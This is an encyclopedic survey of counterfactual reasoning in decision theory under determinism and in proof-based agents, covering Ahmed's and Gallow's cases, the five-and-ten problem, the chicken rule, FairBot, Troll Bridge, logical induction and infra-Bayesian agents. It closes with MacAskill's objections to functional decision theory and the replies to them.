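Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, defend the standard view that all counterpossibles are true. Logicians are still developing alternatives, such as *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) tried to build counterpossible reasoning directly into decision procedures.

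### Determinism and causal decision theory

Supporters of FDT reply that CDT has the same problem. A causal agent who takes both boxes against a perfect predictor believes that he would have got nothing by taking only one, even though the predictor would then have been wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares call this an impossible intervention, because the agent imagines a different act while holding fixed what his decision function returns.

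Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine an agent's decision function returning one act while he freely performs another. If the agent had taken one box, his function would have returned "take one box", and the predictor would have been wrong about him. That is possible as long as the predictor is very reliable but not infallible. Schwarz thinks even Pearl's version of causal decision theory doesn't require the agent to suppose that his act differs from his function's output.

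Determinism makes the charge harder to answer. As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), causal theorists hold fixed whatever an agent can't causally affect, including the distant past and the laws of nature. If the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together settle what the agent will do, so she can't consistently suppose that she acts differently unless she lets one of them vary.

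McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, describes two ways to suppose that an agent in a deterministic world had acted differently. David Lewis kept the past almost entirely as it was and allowed a small "miracle", a local violation of our laws of nature just before the act. Cian Dorr keeps the laws and changes microscopic details of the past, all the way back, while leaving large-scale history much the same. Both methods give the same answer in ordinary decisions, because nothing the agent cares about depends on the miracle or the microscopic details.

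Arif Ahmed devised two cases in which it does, which Schwarz calls Laws and Past in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. In Laws, you have strong evidence that a deterministic system *S* contains the true laws of nature. Raising your hand means affirming *S*, and lowering it means denying *S*. You want to say what is true, so it seems clear that you should raise your hand. But on Lewis's account, if you raise your hand and truly affirm *S*, then if you had lowered it, a miracle would have occurred, *S* would have been false, and your denial would also have been true.

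In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (2022), Gallow adapts the case into a choice between two bets. In this version, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that there are no miracles.

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

You should apparently take bet *a* and collect $10. Now apply Lewis's account:

- If you take *a*, you win $10. Taking *b* instead would have required a miracle, so you would have won $11.
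- If you take *b*, you win $1. Taking *a* instead would have required a miracle, so you would have won nothing.

Bet *b* looks $1 better whichever bet you take, so a causal theorist who uses Lewis's conditionals recommends *b*, even though everyone who takes it expects to end up $9 poorer than those who take *a*.

In Past, you again choose whether to raise or lower your hand. Let DL be the hypothesis that the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with *S*, entails that you will lower it. Suppose it is worth 10 to you for DL to be true and 1 to raise your hand. Your act can't affect what happened 10,000 years ago, so raising your hand seems to gain 1 whether or not DL is true. But if *S* is true, people who raise their hands get 1 and people who lower them get 10. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that you should lower your hand.

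Schwarz agrees with Ahmed about Laws but leans toward disagreeing with him about Past, which looks to him like Newcomb's problem. DL is in effect a prediction, made long ago, that you will lower your hand. It would be good news if it were true, but you can't bring it about. He also thinks some ways of presenting the case make lowering your hand look better than it is. If somebody offers you a bet on DL and settles it by watching your hand, the payoff depends on your act, and a causal theorist would also lower their hand.

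With Dorr's conditionals, CDT gives Ahmed's preferred answer in both cases, because the distant past would have been different if you had acted differently. Schwarz doubts that this is a good reason to lower your hand in Past, since you wouldn't have brought DL about and nothing good would result from your action. Gallow's second pair of bets causes trouble for this approach. The payoffs are the same as in the table, but *a* now pays $10 if the universe began in a certain state and *b* pays $11 if it didn't. You are certain that it did. On Dorr's account, the universe would have begun differently if you had chosen the other bet, so *b* again looks $1 better.

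### Gallow's reply

Gallow wants to say that if you had chosen differently, the laws would still have held, and also that the universe would still have begun in the same state. We normally assume that if each of two things would have been true, both would have been true together. But the laws and the initial state together settle everything that happens, so if both had stayed the same, everything true would still have been true, and nothing would depend on your choice. Gallow's theory lets us accept the two claims separately without combining them.

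It does this by evaluating each conditional in a small causal model. Suppose you could bet that the laws are violated, but don't. Let *B* be 1 if you bet and 0 if you don't, let *M* be 1 if there is a miracle and 0 if there isn't, and let *W* be 1 if you win. Then

W = B × M

The actual values of *B* and *M* are both 0. Setting *B* to 1 and leaving *M* at 0 shows what would have happened if you had bet. *W* is still 0, so you would have lost. A similar model, with a variable for the initial state in place of *M*, shows that you would also have lost a bet that the universe began differently. Gallow requires that the variables in a model can take any combination of values. No correct model can therefore include your choice, the miracle and the initial state, because the absence of a miracle and the actual initial state rule out the other choice. The theory then gives no answer about whether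 the laws and the initial state would both have been the same if you had chosen differently.

One of the eleven objections Schwarz raises in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* concerns two favourable deals. The first pays if there is no miracle, and the second pays if the universe began in its actual state. Gallow's theory recommends accepting each deal, but if they are combined into one, no model covers it and the theory gives no recommendation. Schwarz asks how it could be rational to accept both deals separately but unclear whether to accept them together.

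Gallow replied in a comment on Schwarz's post that combining reasonable bets doesn't always produce a reasonable one. If you take a bet by tossing a coin, you might sensibly bet that it won't land heads, or that it won't land tails, but not that it will land neither heads nor tails. Gallow still thought Schwarz's argument was good, and remained undecided about whether two things that are each outside your control must also be outside your control together.

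In another of Schwarz's cases, with a suitably chosen variable for the laws, Gallow's published rules imply that if you had bet that some past event never happened, it wouldn't have happened. Gallow attributed this result to a simplification made for the paper and said that a stricter condition from earlier work would block it. Schwarz found that condition odd because it requires a model of our world to be correct in miraculous worlds too, where causal relations may differ.

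Other causal theorists have tried different repairs. McNamara proposes a version of CDT that accounts for how a conditional's meaning varies with context. Melissa Fusco emphasises that laws can serve as predictors of what an agent will do. Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what you should do in Past or Laws, because the relevant suppositions may be undefined. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, offers two solutions, one of which adds impossible worlds to the standard theory of conditionals. A causal theorist who accepts that solution has little reason to object to FDT merely because it uses impossible worlds.

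Most versions of CDT don't need impossible suppositions, however. Worlds with slightly different laws or a slightly different past are possible, so conditionals about them aren't all true, and the probabilities stay coherent. The choice between a miracle and a different past also matters only when the agent's payoff depends on the laws or on microscopic history. FDT needs an impossible supposition even to compare taking one box with taking two, unless it is combined with Kocurek's contingent reading. In a deterministic world, that reading raises the same question as CDT, because the agent could have had another algorithm only if the laws or the past had been different.

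## Attempts to compute these counterfactuals in programs

Some researchers looked for an algorithm that an agent could use to work out the consequences of each possible output. The earliest attempts used proofs. An agent that has its own source code and a program describing its surroundings can search for a proof of a statement such as "if I output 'take one box', I receive $1,000,000". It does this for every possible output and returns the one with the best proved result. This search replaces the "mathematical intuition" that Wei Dai left unspecified in UDT.

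Soares and Fallenstein describe a version called proof-based UDT. The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checking whether Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves that some policy leads to each one. It adopts the first policy for which there is a proof. In their Retro Blackmail case, the best outcome is losing nothing. Because the researcher's forecast depends on the same algorithm, there is a proof that refusing to pay leads to this outcome. There is no such proof for paying, since the researcher blackmails agents that pay, so the agent refuses.

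This approach doesn't require anyone to draw a diagram or find the agent's copies. A proof can show that something in the surroundings computes the agent's function, even if its code is different. But the proofs use the ordinary "if … then" of mathematics, which counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. So once an agent can prove that it won't choose an option, it can prove anything about what that option would lead to.

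### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show how an agent that relies on proofs can end up with the $5. The agent knows its own code, and it knows that it will receive whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is more than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

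A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that such a proof exists, though it seems that none should. Löb showed that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for some sentence *P*, then it can also prove *P* itself. This is useful when *P* is about an agent that acts on proofs, because finding a proof of *P* may lead the agent to do something that makes *P* true.

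Let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that *P* has a proof. The agent's search will find it, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent will take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, because its "if" part is false.
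4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this by examining the agent's code.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove *P*. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent's logic is valid. It rejects the $10 because of a true statement about what would follow from taking it, and the statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of this statement "spurious". Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a longer search is more likely to find the proof.

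This agent treats its options unequally, because it takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 if it doesn't. An agent that looked for any proof comparing the two bills, starting with the shortest, would take the $10, because the natural proof, that each bill is worth its face value, is very short. But this depends on the natural proof being shorter than the spurious one. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev adds a long calculation that runs before the agent receives the larger sum. The natural proof has to follow this calculation, which makes it longer, but the spurious proof can ignore it, because that proof concerns an act the agent never performs.

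Slepnev also describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate program and checks their validity. The program can give it a spurious proof that passes every check and leads it to choose the $5. Checking validity therefore isn't enough to protect an agent from bad advice about its own choices.

### Acting against a proof of one's own choice

Spurious proofs work by showing that the agent won't take some option. Nesov and Slepnev's remedy is for the agent to take any option as soon as it finds a proof that it won't take it. They call this "playing chicken with the universe", and researchers now call it the chicken rule. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev combines the rule with an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The agent can use this device to learn whether a proof exists, however long it might be. It then does the following:

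1. If the formal system proves that the agent won't perform some act, perform that act.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff that the system proves would follow from it. If there is an act with no provable payoff, give up.
3. Perform the act with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, the program that fills box B runs the agent's own code. From this program alone, the system can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000. If the system proves only truths, it can't also prove a spurious payoff, such as $42 for taking one box. Proving two different payoffs for the same act would let it prove that the agent won't take one box. The agent would then take one box because of the chicken rule, and the system would have proved something false. The agent therefore finds only the two correct payoffs and takes one box. The same argument leads it to take the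 $10 in the five-and-ten problem.

The rule works by preventing the agent's formal system from proving what the agent will do. The choice is still fixed, and someone who assumes the system is reliable can work it out. But the agent cannot prove that it won't take a given option, so it can still use conditionals to tell good options from bad ones.

No ordinary computer program can implement the device that makes this possible. Slepnev offered the model as a definition of the best choice, and he preferred it to an earlier version in which the agent searched for proofs up to some arbitrary length. The definition covers only problems in which every act has a provable payoff, which excludes many that involve chance or other agents.

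Soares and Fallenstein raise a further difficulty about what counts as an agent. Their algorithm doesn't need a separate chicken rule when it evaluates its own choices. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best outcome, and would therefore choose it. But suppose someone uses the algorithm to find the best output for a program that always outputs "Low", where "High" earns 3, "Medium" earns 2 and "Low" earns 1. Arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "Medium", and so also proves that outputting "Medium" would earn 3. The algorithm may then report that "Medium" is the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also be an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose "High".

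### Programs that cooperate by proof

The theorem behind the five-and-ten problem also led to the most successful result in this line of work. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. In the 1980s, economists had already described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit this program, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other copy defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

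The program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

When two FairBots meet, it might seem equally consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect. Slepnev showed that they cooperate. Call the programs F₁ and F₂, and let *A* be "F₁ cooperates" and *B* be "F₂ cooperates". Then:

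1. If *A* is provable, F₂ finds a proof and cooperates, so *B* is true.
2. If *B* is provable, F₁ finds a proof and cooperates, so *A* is true.
3. If "*A* and *B*" is provable, then each of them is provable, so by the first two steps both are true.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3 from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

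If each FairBot instead defected whenever it could prove its opponent would defect, and cooperated otherwise, both would defect by the same argument. Because the proof depends only on what the programs do, the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even use somewhat different formal systems.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

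- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- Peano arithmetic, with the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

An opponent that always cooperates fails the second condition. FairBot meets it, because there is no proof that a constant defector will cooperate. But to be sure that there is no such proof, PrudentBot has to assume that arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system could prove anything. Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot needs the extra axiom. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, the two programs receive:

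| Opponent | FairBot receives | PrudentBot receives |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 5 | 6 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 5 | 5 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 5 |

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting an unconditional cooperator by comparing the cooperator to a cold virus. A person with a cold could infect their friends, and the virus could mutate and make the person sicker. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus "cooperates" by staying mild, but nobody thinks the person should cooperate in return by spreading it.

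No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that rewards or punishes a particular feature of another program's code. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a program that always defects. Barasz and colleagues doubt that programs like this would arise naturally. They also warn that their results don't yet show that intelligent agents in general would cooperate, since the programs exchange code with perfect reliability and might need to compute for an impractically long time. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computing power, so such cooperation doesn't require unlimited proof searches.

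FairBot doesn't have to solve the problem of impossible suppositions, because it never compares its options. Its programmers decided in advance that it should cooperate with cooperators, so it only has to check whether its opponent is one. A program in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) comes closer to making a decision. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and two copies of it do cooperate. But it doesn't compute what would happen if it defected.

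### When the agent can simulate its predictor

In the halting-oracle version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent. In the problem researchers call "agent simulates predictor", the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can read the agent's code and reason about it. The agent can run the predictor's entire program before choosing.

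If the agent runs the predictor and sees that it forecasts one-boxing, the agent can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000, so it takes both. If it sees a forecast of two-boxing, the payoffs are $0 and $1,000, and it again takes both. Even a weak predictor can follow this short argument and conclude that the agent will take both boxes whatever it sees. The predictor therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent, unable to finish simulating the predictor, might have reasoned only about the link between its choice and the forecast, and received $1,000,000.

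The chicken rule doesn't help, because none of these proofs is spurious. The agent correctly calculates what is in the box and then treats it as fixed. In the discussion below *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one of the researchers admitted that they had "no good story" for this problem, or for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players have different payoffs.

The human who wrote 9 in the $10 division game exploited the same weakness. Choosing a policy without using the observation isn't enough to remove it, because here the agent learns the forecast through its own calculations. The agent would also have to set aside some of the mathematics it has done, as in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi. Demski and Garrabrant call this "logical updatelessness" and list it as an open problem.

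### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule can also go wrong when the agent doesn't face a predictor. In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Abram Demski presents a problem that he credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a flaw in its logic. The payoffs are:

- Cross safely: 10
- Cross and have the bridge explode: −10
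- Wade through the stream instead: 0

In the simplest version, the bridge explodes only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, which the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent. Hardly anyone believes that it is. The agent chooses the act with the highest payoff it can prove. Let *Q* be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Then:

1. Suppose that *Q* is provable and that the agent nevertheless crosses.
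2. The agent crosses only if it has proved a payoff for crossing that is better than −10.
3. Arithmetic has then proved two different payoffs for something that the agent does, so it must be inconsistent.
4. The bridge therefore explodes, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if *Q* is provable, *Q* is true. Arithmetic can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *Q*.

The agent finds a proof of *Q* and wades through the stream. Demski accepts that decision, since an agent that acts only on proofs can never prove its own logic consistent, and so can never prove the bridge safe. But he objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. The agent reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski compares this to an agent that gives up smoking because smoking would be a sign of a lesion.

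The agent makes a clear mistake in a version with probabilities. It crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, which is a form of the chicken rule, and otherwise chooses the act with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001. If it gave a safe crossing even a 1% chance, it would expect to gain about 0.1 by crossing.

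A reader objected that it sounds sensible for the agent not to cross, because crossing would mean it had proved its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski replied with a chess example. A player considering an unusual move shouldn't reject it on the grounds that only a madman would play it and that a madman would also play the rest of the game badly. She has to work out what the move would lead to before she can tell whether it is mad.

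An agent that relies on proofs may therefore find a spurious proof and take the $5 if it lacks the chicken rule, or refuse to cross a safe bridge if it has the rule. Eisenstat originally devised a more abstract form of the problem to refute another proposal for identifying the genuine consequences of an act, by how short their proofs are. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a version of that argument.

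One could also change the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer applies. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this. But a logic of knowledge doesn't by itself determine what would follow from an act the agent won't perform. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers giving the agent beliefs about what each act would lead to, without deriving them by treating the act as a new fact. Such an agent can reject the troll argument, but this leaves open where the beliefs should come from.

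### Probabilities for unproved statements

TDT needs probabilities for the results of calculations that the agent hasn't finished, and Yudkowsky had no general method for assigning them. *Logical Induction* (2016) supplies one, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves these probabilities over time.

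*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method by comparing it to a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices.

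This requirement forces the prices to improve. If the reasoner kept giving a 50% probability to each of a group of statements, 90% of which turned out to be true, a trader could grow rich by buying them. The prices must eventually reflect any such pattern that a fast program can detect, often long before the reasoner could check the statements one by one. An agent can therefore assign sensible probabilities to its own program's possible outputs.

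To make decisions, the agent also needs the expected payoff of each output. The obvious method is to condition on the output, as in EDT. But if the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, then

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

which is undefined. A logical inductor may keep the probability of taking the $10 slightly above zero, so that the fraction has a value. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why this value can still be wrong.

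Conditional probabilities correspond to bets that the reasoner cancels if the condition isn't met. Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day, and a wealthy trader bets that taking the $5 will yield $5 and that taking the $10 will yield nothing. If the trader's bets are large enough to set the prices, the agent takes the $5. The trader was right about the $5, and the reasoner cancels the bets about the $10 because the agent didn't take it. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. The market corrects errors only when somebody loses money on them, so the false belief about the $10 can persist.

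Making the agent uncertain about its hardware doesn't solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. If it thinks about going right, it concludes that it would do so only if it were damaged, and that a damaged agent would come to harm in other ways. So it goes left, even if the path on the right is better.

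A more promising repair is to make the agent occasionally try each option at moments it can't predict. The bets about the $10 then sometimes count, and the trader loses money. But this only shows the agent what happens when it acts unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and rejects anyone who would normally steal. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but an applicant who concluded from this that stealing is profitable wouldn't get the job.

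An agent that usually takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem is misled in the same way if the predictor can't foresee its experiments. Whenever it tries taking only box B, it finds the box empty, as in the test Yudkowsky expected a causal theorist to propose.

Random trials don't get the agent across Troll Bridge either, because in this version the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as an experiment. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, but it eventually notices the argument from Löb's theorem and stops crossing.

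### Changing the source code instead of the answer

Jessica Taylor argued in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) that researchers should stop looking for a theory of impossible suppositions, because reasoning about an incoherent world must eventually reach a contradiction. Taylor imagines a robot that discovers its source code is *A* and then performs act *X*. Later it runs *A* and confirms that it always returns *X* in that situation. Taylor asks in what sense the robot could have done a different act, *Y*.

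One answer, which Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, is that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before choosing, the robot didn't know what it would do, so it could compare the consequences of *X* and *Y*. Once it knows its choice, the comparison is meaningless. Agents that search for proofs already work roughly like this, so the view has the same problem with spurious proofs. The view also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's decisions, because an observer with more computing power may already know what the other agent will do, and for that observer every conditional about the rejected option is trivially true.

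Taylor came to prefer another answer, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had done *Y*, it would have had some other code, *B*, and would have seen *B* when it looked. Nothing in this scenario is impossible, and a proof that *A* returns *X* no longer implies anything strange about doing *Y*, because an agent that did *Y* wouldn't be running *A*. The idea resembles Kocurek's suggestion that an agent could suppose it had used a different algorithm, but Taylor applies it to agents that have read their own code. What the robot sees then depends on its whole policy, including how it would respond to what it sees, so the approach fits UDT better than TDT.

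Demski objected that a world in which the agent has different code may differ from ours in other ways too. Suppose an agent has repeatedly chosen between left, which pays $10, and right, which pays $5, and has learned to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine a world in which its programmers produced an agent that goes right despite this experience. Such worlds might be so unusual that going right often pays $100 in them. The agent would then go right because of features of those worlds that are unrelated to its actual choice.

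Taylor replied that the alternative is even stranger, because in it a program designed to choose the larger sum chooses the smaller one. Taylor agreed that the worlds with different code could be odd in a way that causes problems, and didn't consider the theory finished. Demski found the approach more plausible after the exchange but still expected it to fail in cases like this one.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

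Infra-Bayesianism avoids impossible suppositions by describing the agent's surroundings as a function of its policy. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop the theory, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it was originally meant to fix a problem with most theories of learning, which assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world correctly even though the real world is too complicated for that. An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that specify only part of what will happen. It assumes the worst about the rest and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result.

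*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presented the first working implementation of such an agent for simple problems. In one test, the agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays $1 with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. These probabilities may change every turn, possibly to the agent's disadvantage. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average of at least $0.40 per turn.

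This caution can worsen results. In another test, the better machine sometimes hid a trap with a penalty of 1,000. When 1% of the worlds had traps, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell short of the best possible result by about 40, compared with only 0.4 for an ordinary Bayesian agent with the correct belief. When 99% of the worlds had traps but the Bayesian agent still believed that only 1% did, its typical shortfall was about 610, compared with 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

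Their version of Newcomb's problem puts $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking only the opaque box. The predictor reads this policy, and its accuracy *α* ranges from 0.5, which is pure guessing, to 1. It forecasts one-boxing with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

Since the opaque box is full with probability *q* and the agent collects the extra $1 with probability 1 − *p*, its average reward is

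10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The reward increases with *p* when 20*α* is more than 11, so the agent should always take one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and always take both if it is below. With an accuracy of 0.9, for example, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2. Aryal and colleagues ran the agent at different levels of accuracy, averaging the results over 1,000 rounds, and found that the agent chose the best policy at every level.

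Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule connecting the forecast to the agent's policy, and they note that there was nothing left to learn. Because the agent knew its environment exactly, assuming the worst made no difference. It took one box because in its model the contents of the box depended on its policy, and any agent that maximised the formula above would have done the same.

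Aryal and colleagues say that their agent takes one box "for the correct reason", unlike an evidential agent, which they think misunderstands the causes. But an evidential agent would switch to one-boxing at the same predictor's accuracy, 0.55, so this experiment can't distinguish the two. Newcomb's Soda or XOR Blackmail would be a better test. Aryal and colleagues also report that the same approach finds the best policy in versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, some of which require the agent to randomise.

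An agent with such a model can compare policies without supposing that a fixed function returned a different answer, because the model specifies how the predictor responds to each policy. In the experiment, the researchers could write this rule down because they had designed the predictor. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about decision problems in general. Anyone who describes a problem from outside has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, so different agents can be substituted into the same problem. An agent inside the world has to work out where that boundary is and what else depends on which agent is inside it.

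## How alike two deciders must be for one choice to settle both

An exact copy's behavior depends on the FDT agent's decision function, but the presence of the gene in the chewing-gum case does not. Many real predictors would fall between these two cases, because they would know something about how the agent thinks but couldn't reproduce its thinking.

### Predictors who know little about the agent

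William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve the agent's algorithm. For example, the predictor might check only the agent's nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She might know what he has done before, or have painted the transparent box green because green is his favourite colour and he will struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading of FDT, the agent should treat such forecasts as mere correlations and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this makes the theory much less appealing, since the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation.

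Several readers replied that two-boxing is correct here. One of them, who had edited Soares and Levinstein's paper, suggested asking whether the predictor relies on something the agent can control by deciding. A Scot who takes both boxes doesn't become English, so his box stays full and he gains $1,000. Another reader pointed out that the Scot can make this predictor wrong just by taking both boxes, which wouldn't work against a predictor who accurately simulates him.

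Abram Demski was more sympathetic to MacAskill. He agreed that FDT seems to recommend two-boxing too often, though he doubted that an agent should take one box against every weak predictor. He also thought that the link between nationality and choice might be more than a correlation. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is partly why they take both boxes. When one of them imagines taking one box instead, perhaps he should imagine the others who read it doing the same.

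Whether this matters depends on the predictor's rule. Suppose she fills the box for Scots only if more than half of a large sample took one box. If 45% did, switching the fairy-tale readers to one box would raise the figure to 55% and she would fill the box, so he should take one box. If 30% did, the figure would rise to 40% and she would leave the box empty either way, so he should take both boxes.

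### A small change that reverses the advice

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can flip when almost nothing has changed. In his example, a physical condition *S*, like the lesion in the smoking problem, inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. An FDT agent takes both boxes, because its function has no effect on *S*. But if the money appears because somebody examines *S*, sees that it will lead the agent to take one box, and puts the money in box B, MacAskill expects supporters of FDT to recommend one-boxing, since someone is now making a prediction.

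But there are many cases in between. The person who examines *S* might understand only part of what she is doing, or none of it. Or *S* could become gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point in either series the advice has to change, and MacAskill finds it implausible that the right number of boxes to take could depend on a tiny physical difference.

The reader who had edited Soares and Levinstein's paper answered that good decisions often change suddenly. Someone who wants the cheaper of two hotels will switch as soon as the price of the one they prefer rises a penny above the other's. Demski added that CDT's recommendations can also change suddenly. If a coin determines which of two causal structures an agent faces, a slight change in the coin's bias can reverse what CDT recommends.

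The hotel comparison answers only part of the objection. When the traveller switches, the hotels are almost equally good, so the extra penny matters little. But if a forecast depends on the agent's function either completely or not at all, the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to $999,000 between neighbouring cases.

A supporter of FDT could remove this jump by letting the agent be uncertain. Let *d* be the probability that the forecast depends on her function, and assume that it is always right if it does. The advantage of taking one box is then

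*d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This rises smoothly with *d*, and the advice changes at *d* = 0.001, where the two acts are equally good. However, MacAskill could suppose that the agent knows every physical fact about the case, so that she has no ordinary uncertainty for *d* to represent. The supporter would then have to say either that dependence comes in degrees or that it begins at an exact point in the series.

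The same reader also doubted that the advice changes where MacAskill thinks it does. Someone who examines *S* is responding to a physical fact that the agent's decision doesn't affect, so an FDT agent might take both boxes whether or not anyone examines *S*. This objection moves the point where the advice changes but doesn't remove it, because a predictor who simulates the agent also starts by examining a physical cause of the decision, the state of the agent's brain. The supporter still has to say how much of the agent's reasoning the predictor must work through before the forecast depends on the agent's function.

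### Which function a machine computes

MacAskill's deeper objection is that no physical fact settles whether two machines compute the same function. He compares an ordinary calculator with one made in a foreign country, which shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 2 + 3, ours displays 5 and the foreign one displays −5. If people in that country use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, both machines compute the same function and only the notation differs. If they use it as we do, the foreign machine works out the sum and then reverses its sign.

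MacAskill thinks no further fact settles which function the machine "really" computes. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's function or a different one would likewise depend on how we interpret the simulation. An FDT agent would then take one box or two depending on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

One reader replied with the example of a simulation that outputs "une boîte" when the agent says "one box". The two also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but none of these differences affects how much money the agent gets, because each output of one corresponds to an output of the other.

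This is a good answer to the calculator example. Whatever we call the two functions, someone who sees 5 on one screen can work out what is on the other. The predictor's procedure also determines how to read the simulation's output, because only one of the outputs leads her to fill the box.

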